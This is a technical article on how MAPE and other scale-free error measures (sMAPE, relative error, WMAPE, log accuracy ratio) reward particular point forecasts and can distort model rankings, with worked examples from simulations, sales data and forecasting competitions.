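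On a real test set with positive outcomes, MAPE is always finite, but smaller forecasts keep getting better scores. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each value was the square of a normally distributed number, which makes tiny outcomes probable enough for $\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$ to be infinite. He concluded that a prudent forecaster graded by APE would issue some very small positive number. His choice of $10^{-10}$ had an average APE of 1.00 (100 per cent), the same as a forecast of zero. Forecasting the true mean each day gave an average APE about 258,000 times as large.

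No company would plan around a forecast of $10^{-10}$, so the problem is obvious in that extreme case. But when the minimum is 1, as in the table above, the forecast is 10 for a product that sells about 50 on average, and someone who saw only the forecast might accept it.

### Totals that do not match their parts

Companies often forecast at several levels, such as each shop and the region as a whole, and expect the shops' forecasts to add up to the region's. Means always add up in this way. Medians of order −1 do not, and *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* gives an example with two shops, each with the gamma distribution described above. Each shop's MAPE-optimal forecast is 0.693, so the two add up to 1.386. The best forecast for the total depends on how the shops' sales move together:

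| Correlation between the shops | Mean of the total | MAPE-optimal forecasts of the shops, added up | MAPE-optimal forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.667 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.386 | 2.674 |
| −0.66 | 4 | 1.386 | 3.556 |

When one shop's good months offset the other's bad ones, their total sales vary less relative to their size, so minimising MAPE lowers the forecast for the total less than it lowers the shops' own forecasts. If the shops' sales are uncorrelated, a regional warehouse that minimises its own MAPE will forecast almost twice the shops' combined forecast.

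Forecasters can adjust the figures until they agree, but the adjusted forecasts cannot all be MAPE-optimal. The commentary concludes that firms have to decide whether they care more about a low MAPE or matching totals. Ordinary medians usually do not add up either, but the gap is smaller. In the uncorrelated case, the shops' medians add up to 3.36, while the median of the total is 3.67.

### Fitting a model by MAPE

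So far the forecaster has known the distribution. In practice she fits a model to past cases, and many software packages let her choose MAPE as the quantity to minimise. With inputs $z_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the software then searches for the model $m$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{y_i}\,\big|m(z_i) - y_i\big|$$

Each $1/y_i$ is known in the training data, so minimising MAPE there is the same as minimising mean absolute error with weight $1/y_i$ on case $i$. Regression by mean absolute error estimates the conditional median, and software for it usually accepts weights. De Myttenaere and colleagues use this equivalence to adapt kernel regression, a flexible method, to MAPE. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, choosing the model with the lowest MAPE in the training data leads to the lowest achievable MAPE as the data accumulate.

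That result supports MAPE regression as a way of minimising MAPE, but it also means that more data will not remove the bias. A sufficiently flexible model ends up forecasting the median of order −1 among cases with the same inputs. Suppose the sales of a chain's shops are proportional to their floor area, apart from a multiplicative log-normal error with a median of 1 and $\sigma = 0.8$. Minimising MAPE on a large data set will give a line with 53 per cent of the slope of the line for median sales. Least squares on the same data will give a slope 38 per cent above that of the median line, because it targets the mean.

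The bias shows in how many cases fall on each side of a fitted line. Suppose a software firm fits a line to the costs of 80 past projects by minimising MAPE, and the line under-predicts 60 of them. A median regression would have left about 40 projects on each side. A manager who budgeted from the MAPE line would have set aside too little for three out of four projects.

The split between the two sides also tells the analyst roughly what the MAPE is. Consider any type of model whose forecasts can all be multiplied by a common factor, as the forecasts of a straight line can. At the best fit, no such factor lowers the MAPE further, and setting the derivative with respect to the factor to zero gives

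$$\text{MAPE} \approx \text{share of cases under-predicted} - \text{share over-predicted}$$

The relation is approximate only because a few cases may lie exactly on the line. For the 80 projects it gives (60 − 20)/80, or a MAPE of about 50 per cent. When a model of this type fits closely, with a MAPE of 5 per cent, the cases split about 52.5 to 47.5 on either side of the line, and the bias is hard to see. On a noisy data set with a MAPE of 50 per cent, the split is always near three to one.

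If the fitted forecasts are too low, multiplying them all by a constant can correct their average. This also corrects the individual forecasts if every case is equally uncertain. But if some products are steady and others erratic, minimising MAPE lowers the forecasts for the erratic ones more, so a single factor will leave forecasts too high for the steady products and too low for the erratic ones.

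### Is MAPE improper?

Whether MAPE is improper, as critics sometimes claim, depends on how the grader turns a distribution into the number she scores. The same is true of absolute error.

Scoring a predictive distribution by the APE of its median of order −1 gives a proper, though not strictly proper, scoring rule, because APE is consistent for that median.

If she takes the mean of the reported distribution, the rule is improper. A forecaster who reports the lamp's true distribution gets a forecast of 96 and an expected APE of 62.8 per cent, while the rival who believes that a bulk-order month brings only 140 sales gets a forecast of 80 and an expected APE of 45.7 per cent. Taking the ordinary median is improper too. An honest report then gives a forecast of 80, but a forecaster can lower the expected APE to 36.8 per cent by reporting any distribution with a median of 60.

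The same distinction determines whether an honest point forecaster is penalised. Gneiting considers it legitimate either to announce the scoring function in advance or to ask for a particular functional and use a score that is consistent for it. A forecaster who knows from the start that she will be graded by MAPE can honestly answer 60, because that is the correct answer to the question she was set. If her manager asks for expected sales and then grades her by MAPE, the truthful answer of 96 raises her MAPE by 26 percentage points compared with answering 60. Asking for a "best guess" is hardly better, because the manager will probably read the reply as a mean or a median.

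In principle, a user could convert the MAPE-optimal forecast into the number she needs, but the conversion requires information that a point forecast leaves out. In the log-normal example, she would have to multiply 52.7 by $e^{1.5\sigma^2}$ to recover the mean of 137.7, so she would need to know $\sigma$. If she believed $\sigma$ was 0.5 instead of 0.8, she would get 76.7.

Tofallis objects that models fitted by MAPE "do not predict a simple statistic", which makes them hard to analyse. This objection is stronger in practice than in theory, because MAPE does have a precise target, the median of order −1. It is hard to see what the lamp shop would use the forecast of 60 for. If a missing lamp costs the owner 4 dollars and a surplus one 1 dollar, as before, stocking 60 lamps would cost her 169 dollars a month on average, compared with 114 dollars for the best stock, which is 120 lamps.

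## How MAPE changes the ranking of models

Companies and researchers use MAPE mostly to choose between models, so its bias towards low forecasts does the most harm when it changes which model ranks first. Simulations can show this directly because the researcher knows in advance which model should rank first.

### Three forecasters and a volatile asset

Gneiting used his 100,000 simulated values of a volatile asset to compare forecasts, one of which was clearly the best. Each day's value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero, so the mean of the value equals that number's variance. This mean changes from day to day and averages 1 over the long run.

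Three forecasters compete. The statistician knows each day's variance and forecasts it, so she always issues the true conditional mean. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05. Gneiting then added a fourth, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows and also learns the scoring function in advance, so he can issue the optimal point forecast for it. Under squared error he forecasts the variance, as she does. Under absolute error he forecasts the median, which is 0.455 times the variance. Under relative error, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome, he forecasts 2.366 times the variance. Under absolute percentage error he forecasts $10^{-10}$.

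| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician ranks first only under squared error. Her absolute percentage error is 18 times that of the pessimist, who knows nothing about the asset.

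The percentage errors are so large because some outcomes are almost zero. When a forecast $x$ is far above the outcome $y$, the percentage error is close to $x/y$, so the average is close to $x$ times the average of $1/y$. Dividing each MAPE in the table by the forecaster's average forecast gives 280,000 for the pessimist, 279,000 for the optimist and 258,000 for the statistician. The MAPE column therefore measures little except how high the forecasts are. Another run of the simulation could produce different figures, since a few tiny outcomes dominate the average, but the pessimist would still have the lowest MAPE.

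The pessimist also beats the statistician on absolute error, with a score of 0.96 against 0.97, even though absolute error does not divide by an outcome that can be close to zero. The asset value falls below its mean on 68 per cent of days, so a forecast of the mean is usually too high, and absolute error rewards the median. The mismatch between forecast and score is therefore a general problem, but MAPE is the most severe common case because the forecast it rewards is furthest from the one most users expect.

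Mr. Bayes has the best score in every column, tying with the statistician under squared error. Both work from the same distribution, so his advantage under the other three scores comes entirely from reporting a different feature of it.

Modellers can gain the same advantage by accident. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare methods by MAE after training the proposed method on absolute error and every competitor on squared error. The competitors are at the same disadvantage as the statistician, because they estimate the mean while MAE favours the median.

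*Foundation or Formula?* gives a current example in which one model takes both roles. On simulated products that sell in only three months out of ten, TimesFM-3 forecasts the median of its predictive distribution, which is close to zero. The paper also scored the average of the model's nine quantiles, which approximates the mean, and compared both forecasts with Croston-SBA, a classical method for products that sell only occasionally. MASE is a scaled absolute error, and RMSSE is a scaled RMSE. The ranges cover four lengths of sales history.

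| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Croston-SBA | 0.92–1.03 | 0.69–0.76 |

With median forecasts, TimesFM-3 looks about a quarter better than Croston-SBA by MASE but worse by RMSSE. Once TimesFM-3 also reports a mean, the two methods are level on both measures. A buyer who saw only the MASE scores for the median forecasts would choose TimesFM-3 for an advantage that comes from forecasting close to zero, and the paper notes that such forecasts imply persistent stock-outs.

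### Selecting the true model

Software engineering researchers call MAPE the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE) and use it to compare models that predict project costs. *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (Foss et al., 2002) concludes that MMRE does not select the best model, and that 15 to 25 years of results on prediction models in the field are therefore unreliable.

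Tofallis (2015) reached a similar conclusion using simulated data with multiplicative errors, which make the scatter grow with the level of the data. He found MAPE far worse for choosing between models than the log accuracy ratio, which is the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value.

Suppose each outcome is 10 multiplied by a log-normal factor with a median of 1 and $\sigma = 0.4$, and an analyst has to choose between three models, one that always forecasts 9, one that always forecasts 10 and one that always forecasts 11. Expected MAPE is lowest for a forecast of $10\,e^{-0.16}$, or about 8.5, so 9 has a better expected score than 10, even though 10 is the median outcome. The table gives each model's expected MAPE and its approximate chance of having the best score in a sample of 30.

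| Constant | Expected MAPE | Chosen by MAPE | Chosen by squared log ratio | Chosen by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31.4% | 87% | 24% | 5% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 12% | 51% | 31% |
| 11 | 38.0% | 1% | 26% | 64% |

The expected MAPEs differ by only a few percentage points, yet this decides the choice in nearly nine samples out of ten. A larger sample makes the problem worse. With 300 points, an analyst who selects by MAPE would choose 9 almost every time, while one who selects by the log ratio would choose 10 about 97 per cent of the time.

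The last column shows that the correct choice depends on the target. The constant 10 is the median of the outcomes. The mean is $10\,e^{0.08}$, or about 10.8, because the random factor is right-skewed. An analyst who selects by MSE therefore chooses 11 in about two thirds of the samples. That choice is right if she needs the mean, for example to budget for the total cost of many projects, because 11 is the closest of the three to 10.8.

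Counting 10 as correct assumes that the user wants the median, and the log ratio does well partly because it shares that target. Tofallis proves that a least-squares fit on the log ratio predicts the geometric mean, which for log-normal data is the median. MAPE does badly whether the user wants the mean or the median, because 9 is the furthest of the three from the mean and is further from the median than 10 is. A simulation that counts 10 as correct is therefore fair evidence against MAPE, but much weaker evidence that the log ratio is the best replacement.

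Foss and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion about 15 to 25 years of research than a simulation can support. Choosing a model by MAPE goes wrong when the candidates differ in the overall level of their predictions, as the three constants do by design. Published comparisons of cost models go wrong only to the extent that their models differ in the same way.

### Managers, stock analysts and a sales contest

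With real data, the true model is unknown. An analyst can still check whether MAPE gives a better score to the lower of two forecasts that contain much the same information.

Davydenko and Fildes asked whether a consumer goods company gained anything by letting its managers change the software's sales forecasts. The managers changed 4,779 of the 6,882 forecasts, and 71 per cent of the changes were increases. On average, an upward change raised the forecast by about half, and a downward change cut it by a quarter.

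The managers' changes made the forecasts worse by MAPE, trimmed to remove the most extreme percentages, but better by the median percentage error. Davydenko and Fildes then divided the managers' MAE by the software's for each product and took the geometric mean of the ratios. The changes also helped on average by this measure, so a firm that looked only at MAPE might have told its managers to stop making them.

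Suppose, for example, that a product's sales are log-normal with a median of 100 and $\sigma = 0.5$, and the software forecasts 66. A manager who knows about a coming promotion raises the forecast by half, to the median.

| Forecast | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 66 | 53 | 40% |
| Manager, 100 | 43 | 43% |

The manager removes almost a fifth of the absolute error, and her MAPE goes up.

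An earlier study of several companies by Fildes and others, which Davydenko and Fildes discuss, fits this pattern. Measured by MAPE, upward changes to forecasts made no significant difference to accuracy, while downward changes improved it significantly. MAPE may be only part of the cause, because managers may also be too optimistic when they raise a forecast. In that case, some of the upward changes really did make forecasts worse, and a percentage error cannot separate the two explanations.

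Stock price forecasts allow a cleaner comparison because different rules can be applied to the same information. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, published in *Operations Research* in 2017, takes analysts' price forecasts from a commercial database and combines them by different rules. Rules that always produce a number below the mean or median of the analysts' forecasts generally scored better on percentage errors, while rules that always produce a higher number ranked better on relative error. The geometric mean is a rule of the first kind. For forecasts of 80 and 120, it gives about 98, while the ordinary mean gives 100. A researcher who compared the two by MAPE might conclude that the geometric mean makes better use of the analysts' knowledge, when it only lowers the combined forecast.

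Some contest entrants exploit this effect on purpose. Kaggle's 2015 competition to predict sales at Rossmann drugstores graded entries by root mean squared percentage error (RMSPE), which pulls forecasts down even more than MAPE does. *rossmann store sales* (2015) multiplied all its final predictions by 0.98 because that gave the best fit to the public leaderboard, and it finished 14th out of 3,303 teams with an RMSPE of 0.10999. *kaggle forecasting* used a factor of 0.985. In cross-validation, which tested the model on parts of the data it had not seen, the gain was smaller than the random variation between the parts, but the factor improved the score on both the public and the final leaderboard.

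Theory gives nearly the same factor. For a log-normal quantity, the best forecast under squared percentage error is $e^{-1.5\sigma^2}$ times the median. With errors of around 10 per cent, $\sigma$ is about 0.1 and the factor is 0.985, which lowers the expected RMSPE from 0.1009 to 0.0998. The second entrant reports that a score of 0.11839 would have placed 379th and a score of 0.11974 would have placed 516th, so an improvement of 0.001 in that part of the table gains about a hundred places. A team that did not multiply its forecasts by the factor would have dropped behind rivals whose models were no better.

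### A reordering with another cause

Some changes in ranking under MAPE have causes other than its asymmetry. *Foundation or Formula?* attributes a reordering of models on one simulated seasonal process to the asymmetry, but the reordering disappears when MASE and MAPE are compared over the same four series lengths.

The paper's explanation also cannot account for the size of the gap between the seasonal naive forecast, which has a MAPE of 2.36 per cent, and automatic ARIMA, which has one of 2.86 per cent. All the series on this process start at about 100, and the better methods have MAPEs between 2 and 3 per cent, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.03. At that level of noise, the MAPE-optimal forecast is only 0.1 per cent below the median, or a tenth of a unit.

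Averaged over the four lengths, the paper's MASE figures rank the six methods in the same order as MAPE on five of seven simulated processes. On a sixth, a trending process, TimesFM-3 is first by MAPE and third by MASE, while an average of three classical methods is third by MAPE and first by MASE. These two methods differ by less than 2 per cent on either measure, too little for this simulation to separate them reliably. On the seventh, the third and fourth methods swap places. MAPE changes the ranking so little because the processes have levels near or above 100 and modest noise.

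### Studies that find little difference

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas et al., 2022) reviews the measures in common use and compares them in a large empirical study to see whether the choice between them matters in practice. It finds only small discrepancies, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors.

This is evidence against the idea that MAPE routinely produces nonsense, and it deserves more weight than a simulation built to make MAPE fail. An important limit is that the study looks at average ranks, which hide two of the ways MAPE misleads. If an analyst ranks the methods on each series separately and then averages the ranks, a product with tiny sales cannot dominate the result, because its ranking counts the same as any other, however large its percentage errors. Small denominators then matter only within a series,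 where the weights $1/y$ hardly vary if the product has steady sales.

Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, compared how MAE and MSE rank models. These two metrics are easier to compare because neither divides by the outcome. They tested ten models on 1,290 series of traffic to applications run by Alipay, a payment company: five neural networks trained on the company's own data, three foundation models used without further training, and two simple baselines. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that their main findings do not depend on the choice of metric.

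| Model | Type | Rank by MAE | Rank by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained network | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Trained network | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 5 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Trained network | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Trained network | 7 | 4 |
| DLinear | Trained network | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | Baseline | 9 | 9 |
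| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 10 | 10 |

That conclusion holds for the winner and the bottom three, but among the six models ranked second to seventh, the correlation between the two orders is −0.26. The overall correlation is high because the best model is good by any measure and the worst three are poor by any measure. Adding a few weak baselines to a benchmark raises this kind of correlation but doesn't help a user choose between PatchTST and Chronos-2.

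All three foundation models fall in the ranking when the measure changes from MAE to MSE, and three of the trained networks rise. Xue and colleagues attribute this to MSE's greater sensitivity to large errors. The foundation models may also fall because they report medians, which should rank lower under MSE than under MAE. TimesFM-3 reports its median, and on the simulated intermittent products in *Foundation or Formula?* the older TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-2 and TiRex all scored much as a median forecast would. Scoring the mean of each foundation model's predictive distribution by MSE would show how much of the fall comes from reporting medians.

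The rankings agreed more closely when the series were more predictable. Xue and colleagues sorted the series into eight groups, four of which were highly forecastable. Rank correlations averaged 0.87 in those four groups, ranging from 0.75 to 0.98, and 0.64 in the four less forecastable groups, ranging from 0.44 to 0.81. For individual forecasting tasks, the model with the best MAE also had the best MSE only 54 per cent of the time.

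Replacing MAE with MAPE would probably widen the disagreement with MSE. For a log-normal quantity, the log of the median, which minimizes expected MAE, is $0.5\sigma^2$ below the log of the mean. The log of the prediction that minimizes expected MAPE is $1.5\sigma^2$ below it. On the log scale, a model that predicts the mean is therefore three times as far from the MAPE optimum as from the MAE optimum.

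### When the rankings should agree

Whether MAPE picks the better model depends on how noisy the outcomes are and whether the competing models predict the same feature of the distribution.

Suppose models A and B both forecast log-normal sales, and both are correct given what they know. Model A has better inputs, so its forecast distribution has a smaller $\sigma$. A then has the lower MAPE, whether both models issue means or both issue medians. MAPE ranks the better-informed model first as long as the models have a common target, which is one reason why studies that compare broadly similar methods find little disagreement between error measures.

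Now suppose A forecasts the mean and B issues the MAPE-optimal forecast. This gives B an advantage on MAPE, and the table shows how much worse B's information can be before A has the lower MAPE.

| $\sigma$ of model A | MAPE of model A | Model B still wins if its $\sigma$ is below | Extra uncertainty B can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 0.101 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.33 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.68 | 36% |
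| 0.8 | 115% | no limit | no limit |

At $\sigma = 0.1$, which is typical of a large region's electricity load, B can have a lower MAPE than A only if it is practically as good as A. At $\sigma = 0.5$, B can have the lower MAPE even if its $\sigma$ is more than a third larger than A's. At $\sigma = 0.8$, A's MAPE is above 100 per cent, which is worse than the 100 per cent MAPE of always forecasting zero.

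MAPE probably ranks forecasts of a whole country's electricity load much as MAE or RMSE would. For sales of individual products in individual shops, the MAPE ranking may depend largely on which model forecasts lower. MAPE is most likely to mislead when an analyst compares models that were trained differently, for instance a regression fitted by least squares, a quantile model that predicts medians and a neural network trained on MAPE itself.

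### Multiplying the forecasts by a constant

An analyst can use just the forecasts and outcomes to check whether the overall level of a model's forecasts affects the comparison. She multiplies all of the model's forecasts by a constant $c$ slightly below one, such as 0.95, and recalculates the MAPE. This adds no information about which months or products will sell well, so if the MAPE improves, part of any gap between this model and a lower-forecasting rival may come from level.

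She can also find the best constant without trial and error. The MAPE of the scaled forecasts is

$$\text{MAPE}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|c\,x_i - y_i|}{y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{x_i}{y_i}\,\left|\,c - \frac{y_i}{x_i}\,\right|$$

This is a weighted sum of absolute errors, with $c$ as the forecast and the ratios $y_i/x_i$ as the outcomes. The best $c$ is therefore the median of those ratios, weighted by $x_i/y_i$.

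The five months of the lamp shop show how it works. The months are in order of the ratio of sales to forecast:

| Month | Forecast | Sold | Sold ÷ forecast | Weight | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 100 | 125 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 90 | 150 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 5.35 |

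Half the total weight is 2.675, which the running total passes in month 1, so the best constant is 0.8. Cutting every forecast by a fifth has this effect:

| | MAPE | MAE | RMSE | Total forecast (total sold: 495) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 31% | 29 | 32.9 | 470 |
| Forecasts × 0.8 | 22.4% | 27 | 40.5 | 376 |

The original forecasts were already 5 per cent too low in total. Cutting them by a fifth leaves the shop 119 lamps short over five months, but still lowers the MAPE by more than a quarter. If a rival model had a MAPE of 25 per cent, the owner would have no reason to think that its forecasts contained more information about lamp sales than her own.

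To compare two models, the analyst multiplies each model's forecasts by the constant that minimises its MAPE, then compares the resulting MAPEs. Models A and B above have a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and 0.6. As issued, A's forecasts have a MAPE of 50 per cent and B's have 45, so B ranks first. Multiplying A's forecasts by their best constant, 0.69, lowers their MAPE to 38 per cent. B's forecasts are already at their optimum, so their MAPE stays at 45. A now ranks first, which shows that B's lead came from the level of its forecasts and that A has the better information.

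The analyst should fit the constants on separate data, such as the validation period, and apply them unchanged to the test period. Otherwise each model gets a small advantage from fitting the test outcomes. The gain from a constant can also be smaller than the noise, as the Rossmann entrant found with his 0.985, so a tiny improvement on a short test set is weak evidence.

When sales are right-skewed, scaling down even a perfect forecast of the mean will nearly always improve its MAPE, so an improvement does not show that the model forecasts too high. A user who needs the mean should keep the original forecasts. The scaled ones are only for comparing models.

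Minimising MAPE lowers forecasts more for erratic products than for steady ones, so a single constant cannot fully remove the advantage of a model trained on MAPE. If the products differ widely in predictability, the analyst can repeat the calculation separately for the steady and the erratic ones.

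## Other scale-free measures and the forecast each one rewards

In 1982 the M-competition compared forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, mostly from business and economics. Zellner (1986) argued that a Bayesian method had won because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield (1988) re-examined the data and found that just five series largely determined the RMSE ranking. Armstrong and Collopy recount this episode and conclude that RMSE is unsuitable for comparing accuracy across series.

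A single large series can determine which model has the lower RMSE. Suppose a warehouse has 100 products, and a model misses by 10,000 units on the highest-volume product and by 10 units on each of the others. A rival model that misses by 9,990 units on the highest-volume product and by 40 on each of the others has a lower RMSE, even though its errors are four times as large on 99 of the products.

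A scale-free measure divides each error by another quantity in the same units, which removes the units. The choice of divisor affects which forecast has the lowest expected score. MAPE divides by the outcome, so its target is the median of order −1. The alternatives divide by the forecast, a mixture of forecast and outcome, total sales, or the typical size of past changes.

### Symmetric MAPE

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides by the average of the forecast and the outcome:

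$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{|x_i - y_i|}{(x_i + y_i)/2}$$

Symmetric MAPE gives the same score if the forecast and the outcome swap places. A forecast of 100 for an outcome of 150 scores 40 per cent, and so does a forecast of 150 for an outcome of 100. Goodwin and Lawton objected that, for a fixed outcome, it penalises under-forecasts more than equally large over-forecasts. If sales are 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67 per cent and a forecast of 150 scores 40 per cent, though both miss by 50.

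For positive forecasts and outcomes, sMAPE depends only on their ratio, and it treats a forecast of half the outcome like a forecast of twice the outcome. In fact each term equals

$$2\tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\ln(x/y)\big|\right)$$

which is close to $|\ln(x/y)|$ for small errors and levels off at 2, or 200 per cent, for very large ones.

Raising the forecast $x$ by a small amount changes the penalty at a rate of $4y/(x + y)^2$, upwards for outcomes $y$ below the forecast and downwards for outcomes above it. The best forecast is therefore a median after reweighting by $y/(x+y)^2$. Because this weight depends on the forecast, the weighting theorem does not apply, and the target has no familiar name. For a log-normal quantity, the best forecast is the ordinary median, because both the penalty and the distribution are symmetric on the log scale. For the lamp it is also the median, 80, which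 has an expected sMAPE of 42.0 per cent, against 43.8 for a forecast of 60 and 49.1 for the mean of 96.

For a fair die, the forecast that minimises expected sMAPE is 4, with an expected score of 46.2 per cent, against 47.5 per cent for a forecast of 3. MAPE rewards a forecast of 2 for the same die, so sMAPE removes the strong downward pull. But 4 is above the mean of 3.5, and few users would ask for it.

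Zeros are a more serious problem for sMAPE. When nothing sells, every positive forecast scores 200 per cent, so forecasts of 1 and 1,000 look equally bad. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, also points out that for counts the best forecast is always a whole number, and that it is zero for products with enough months without sales. If a zero forecast scores 0 in a month without sales, it scores 200 per cent only in months with sales, while a positive forecast scores 200 per cent in every month without them. Zero must therefore be the best forecast when more than half the months have no sales. Kolassa considers sMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous" and advises against using it.

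Negative values add another problem, because forecasters have used several formulas under the same name. Armstrong's original version divides by $x + y$ without absolute values. If a share price changes by 3 and the forecast was −2, that version gives 1,000 per cent. If the change is 2 and the forecast was −3, it gives −1,000 per cent, so the average error for these two bad forecasts is zero. Hyndsight lists published claims that one version lies between −200 and 200 and that another cannot exceed 100, but both claims are wrong when the data can be negative.

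In 2025 the practitioner forecasting journal *Foresight* ran a special feature on sMAPE, which Hyndman opened with a history of the measure. Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposed a modified version, msMAPE, meant to handle both large values and series with many zeros, as long as forecasts and outcomes are non-negative. In response, Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, urged forecasters to simulate how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations before adopting it.

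A small calculation of this kind is informative even for a much simpler repair, such as adding 1 to the sum $x + y$ in the denominator. Suppose a product sells 10 units in 30 per cent of months and nothing in the rest:

| Forecast | Expected sMAPE | After adding 1 to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 (mean) | 172% | 135% |
| 10 | 140% | 127% |

The repair avoids division by zero and makes the score finite and continuous near zero. But a forecast of zero still scores best by a wide margin, so the score does not reward useful forecasts.

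### Dividing by the forecast

The relative error $|x - y|/x$ divides by the forecast $x$, so the error of a forecast that is too high can never exceed 100 per cent, whereas a forecast close to zero can have a very large error.

For an outcome below the forecast, the penalty is $1 - y/x$, which rises at a rate of $y/x^2$ as the forecast rises. For an outcome above it, the penalty falls at the same rate. At the best forecast the two effects balance:

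$$\int_0^x y f(y)\,dy = \int_x^\infty y f(y)\,dy$$

This is the median after reweighting by $y$, or the median of order 1. In a shop, half of all units sell in months with sales below this number and half in months with sales above it. For the lamp, the five outcomes contribute 10, 12, 20, 24 and 30 units to the mean of 96. The running total passes half the mean, 48, at the fourth outcome, so the best forecast is that outcome, 120.

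Expected relative error is lowest when the forecast is the median of order 1. For a log-normal quantity this is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2}$, which is as far above the mean on the log scale as the mean is above the median. With a median of 100 and $\sigma = 0.8$, the mean is 138 and the best forecast under relative error is 190. This is why rules that gave higher forecasts ranked better on relative error in the stock price comparison in *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*.

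When the outcome is zero, any positive forecast has a relative error of 100 per cent, so months without sales do not affect the best forecast. For the product that sells 10 units in 30 per cent of months, the best forecast is 10, more than three times its average sales. A shop that ordered that amount every month would soon build up unsold stock.

### Weighted MAPE

Weighted MAPE, which business software often labels WMAPE or WAPE, adds up the absolute errors first and then divides by total sales:

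$$\text{WMAPE} = \frac{\sum |x_i - y_i|}{\sum y_i}$$

The lamp shop's five forecasts missed by 145 lamps in total, and the shop sold 495, so its WMAPE is 29.3 per cent. A single month with low sales can no longer dominate the result, and WMAPE is undefined only if every month has no sales.

On any one test set, WMAPE's denominator, total sales, is the same for all models, so WMAPE ranks them exactly as MAE does. It rewards forecasting the median as long as that total covers many cases. This condition is needed because total sales also depend on the outcomes being forecast. If the analyst calculates WMAPE for each month separately and averages the results, she is back to MAPE.

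Short test periods lie in between. If a product sells either 50 or 150 units each month, with equal probability and independently of other months, every forecast from 50 to 150 has the same expected absolute error.

| Forecast | One-month periods | Two-month periods | Very long periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 150 | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Calculating WMAPE for each product over a few weeks and then averaging across products still favours models that forecast low. This preference fades as the period gets longer. Calculating one ratio over all products avoids the preference, but the products that sell most then dominate the score, so the five largest series could again decide the ranking even though the score has no units.

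### The logarithm of the ratio

The log accuracy ratio, $\ln(x/y)$, gives errors by the same factor the same size. Tofallis recommends squaring it, and the proof that this rewards the geometric mean takes only a few steps. Since $\ln(x/y) = \ln x - \ln y$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\ln x - \ln Y\big)^2$$

This is an ordinary squared error for forecasting $\ln Y$, so the best value of $\ln x$ is the mean of $\ln Y$. Undoing the logarithm gives

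$$x^* = e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln Y]}$$

which is the geometric mean of $Y$. For the lamp it is 78.6, well below the mean of 96, so a user who needs the mean must correct the forecast upwards or choose another score, such as QLIKE.

The absolute log ratio, $|\ln x - \ln y|$, rewards forecasting the ordinary median for any distribution. It is the absolute error between $\ln x$ and $\ln y$, so the best choice of $\ln x$ is the median of $\ln Y$. Because taking logarithms preserves the order of the outcomes, this is the logarithm of the median of $Y$.

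A zero outcome makes the log ratio infinite, and an outcome near zero still carries a lot of weight, though less than under MAPE. For example, a forecast of 5 for an outcome of 0.01 has about 2,000 times the percentage error of a forecast of 125 for an outcome of 100. Its squared log ratio is about 775 times as large, and its absolute log ratio is about 28 times as large.

Analysts often add 1 to both forecast and outcome before taking logarithms, so that zeros are allowed. The best forecast then depends on the constant added. For the product that sells 10 units in 30 per cent of months, it is 1.05 when the constant is 1 and 0.07 when the constant is 0.01. The mean is 3 and the median is 0, and neither forecast is a quantity the shop would want to know. The measure also stops being scale-free, because adding 1 has a different effect when the shop counts in dozens.

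*Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends two summaries of the log ratio for models of the radiation belts, the zones of charged particles around the Earth. The median log accuracy ratio measures bias. The median symmetric accuracy takes the median size of the log ratio and converts it back to a percentage. For the lamp shop's five months, the median symmetric accuracy is 25 per cent and the median log ratio is 0.18, which means the typical forecast was 20 per cent too high.

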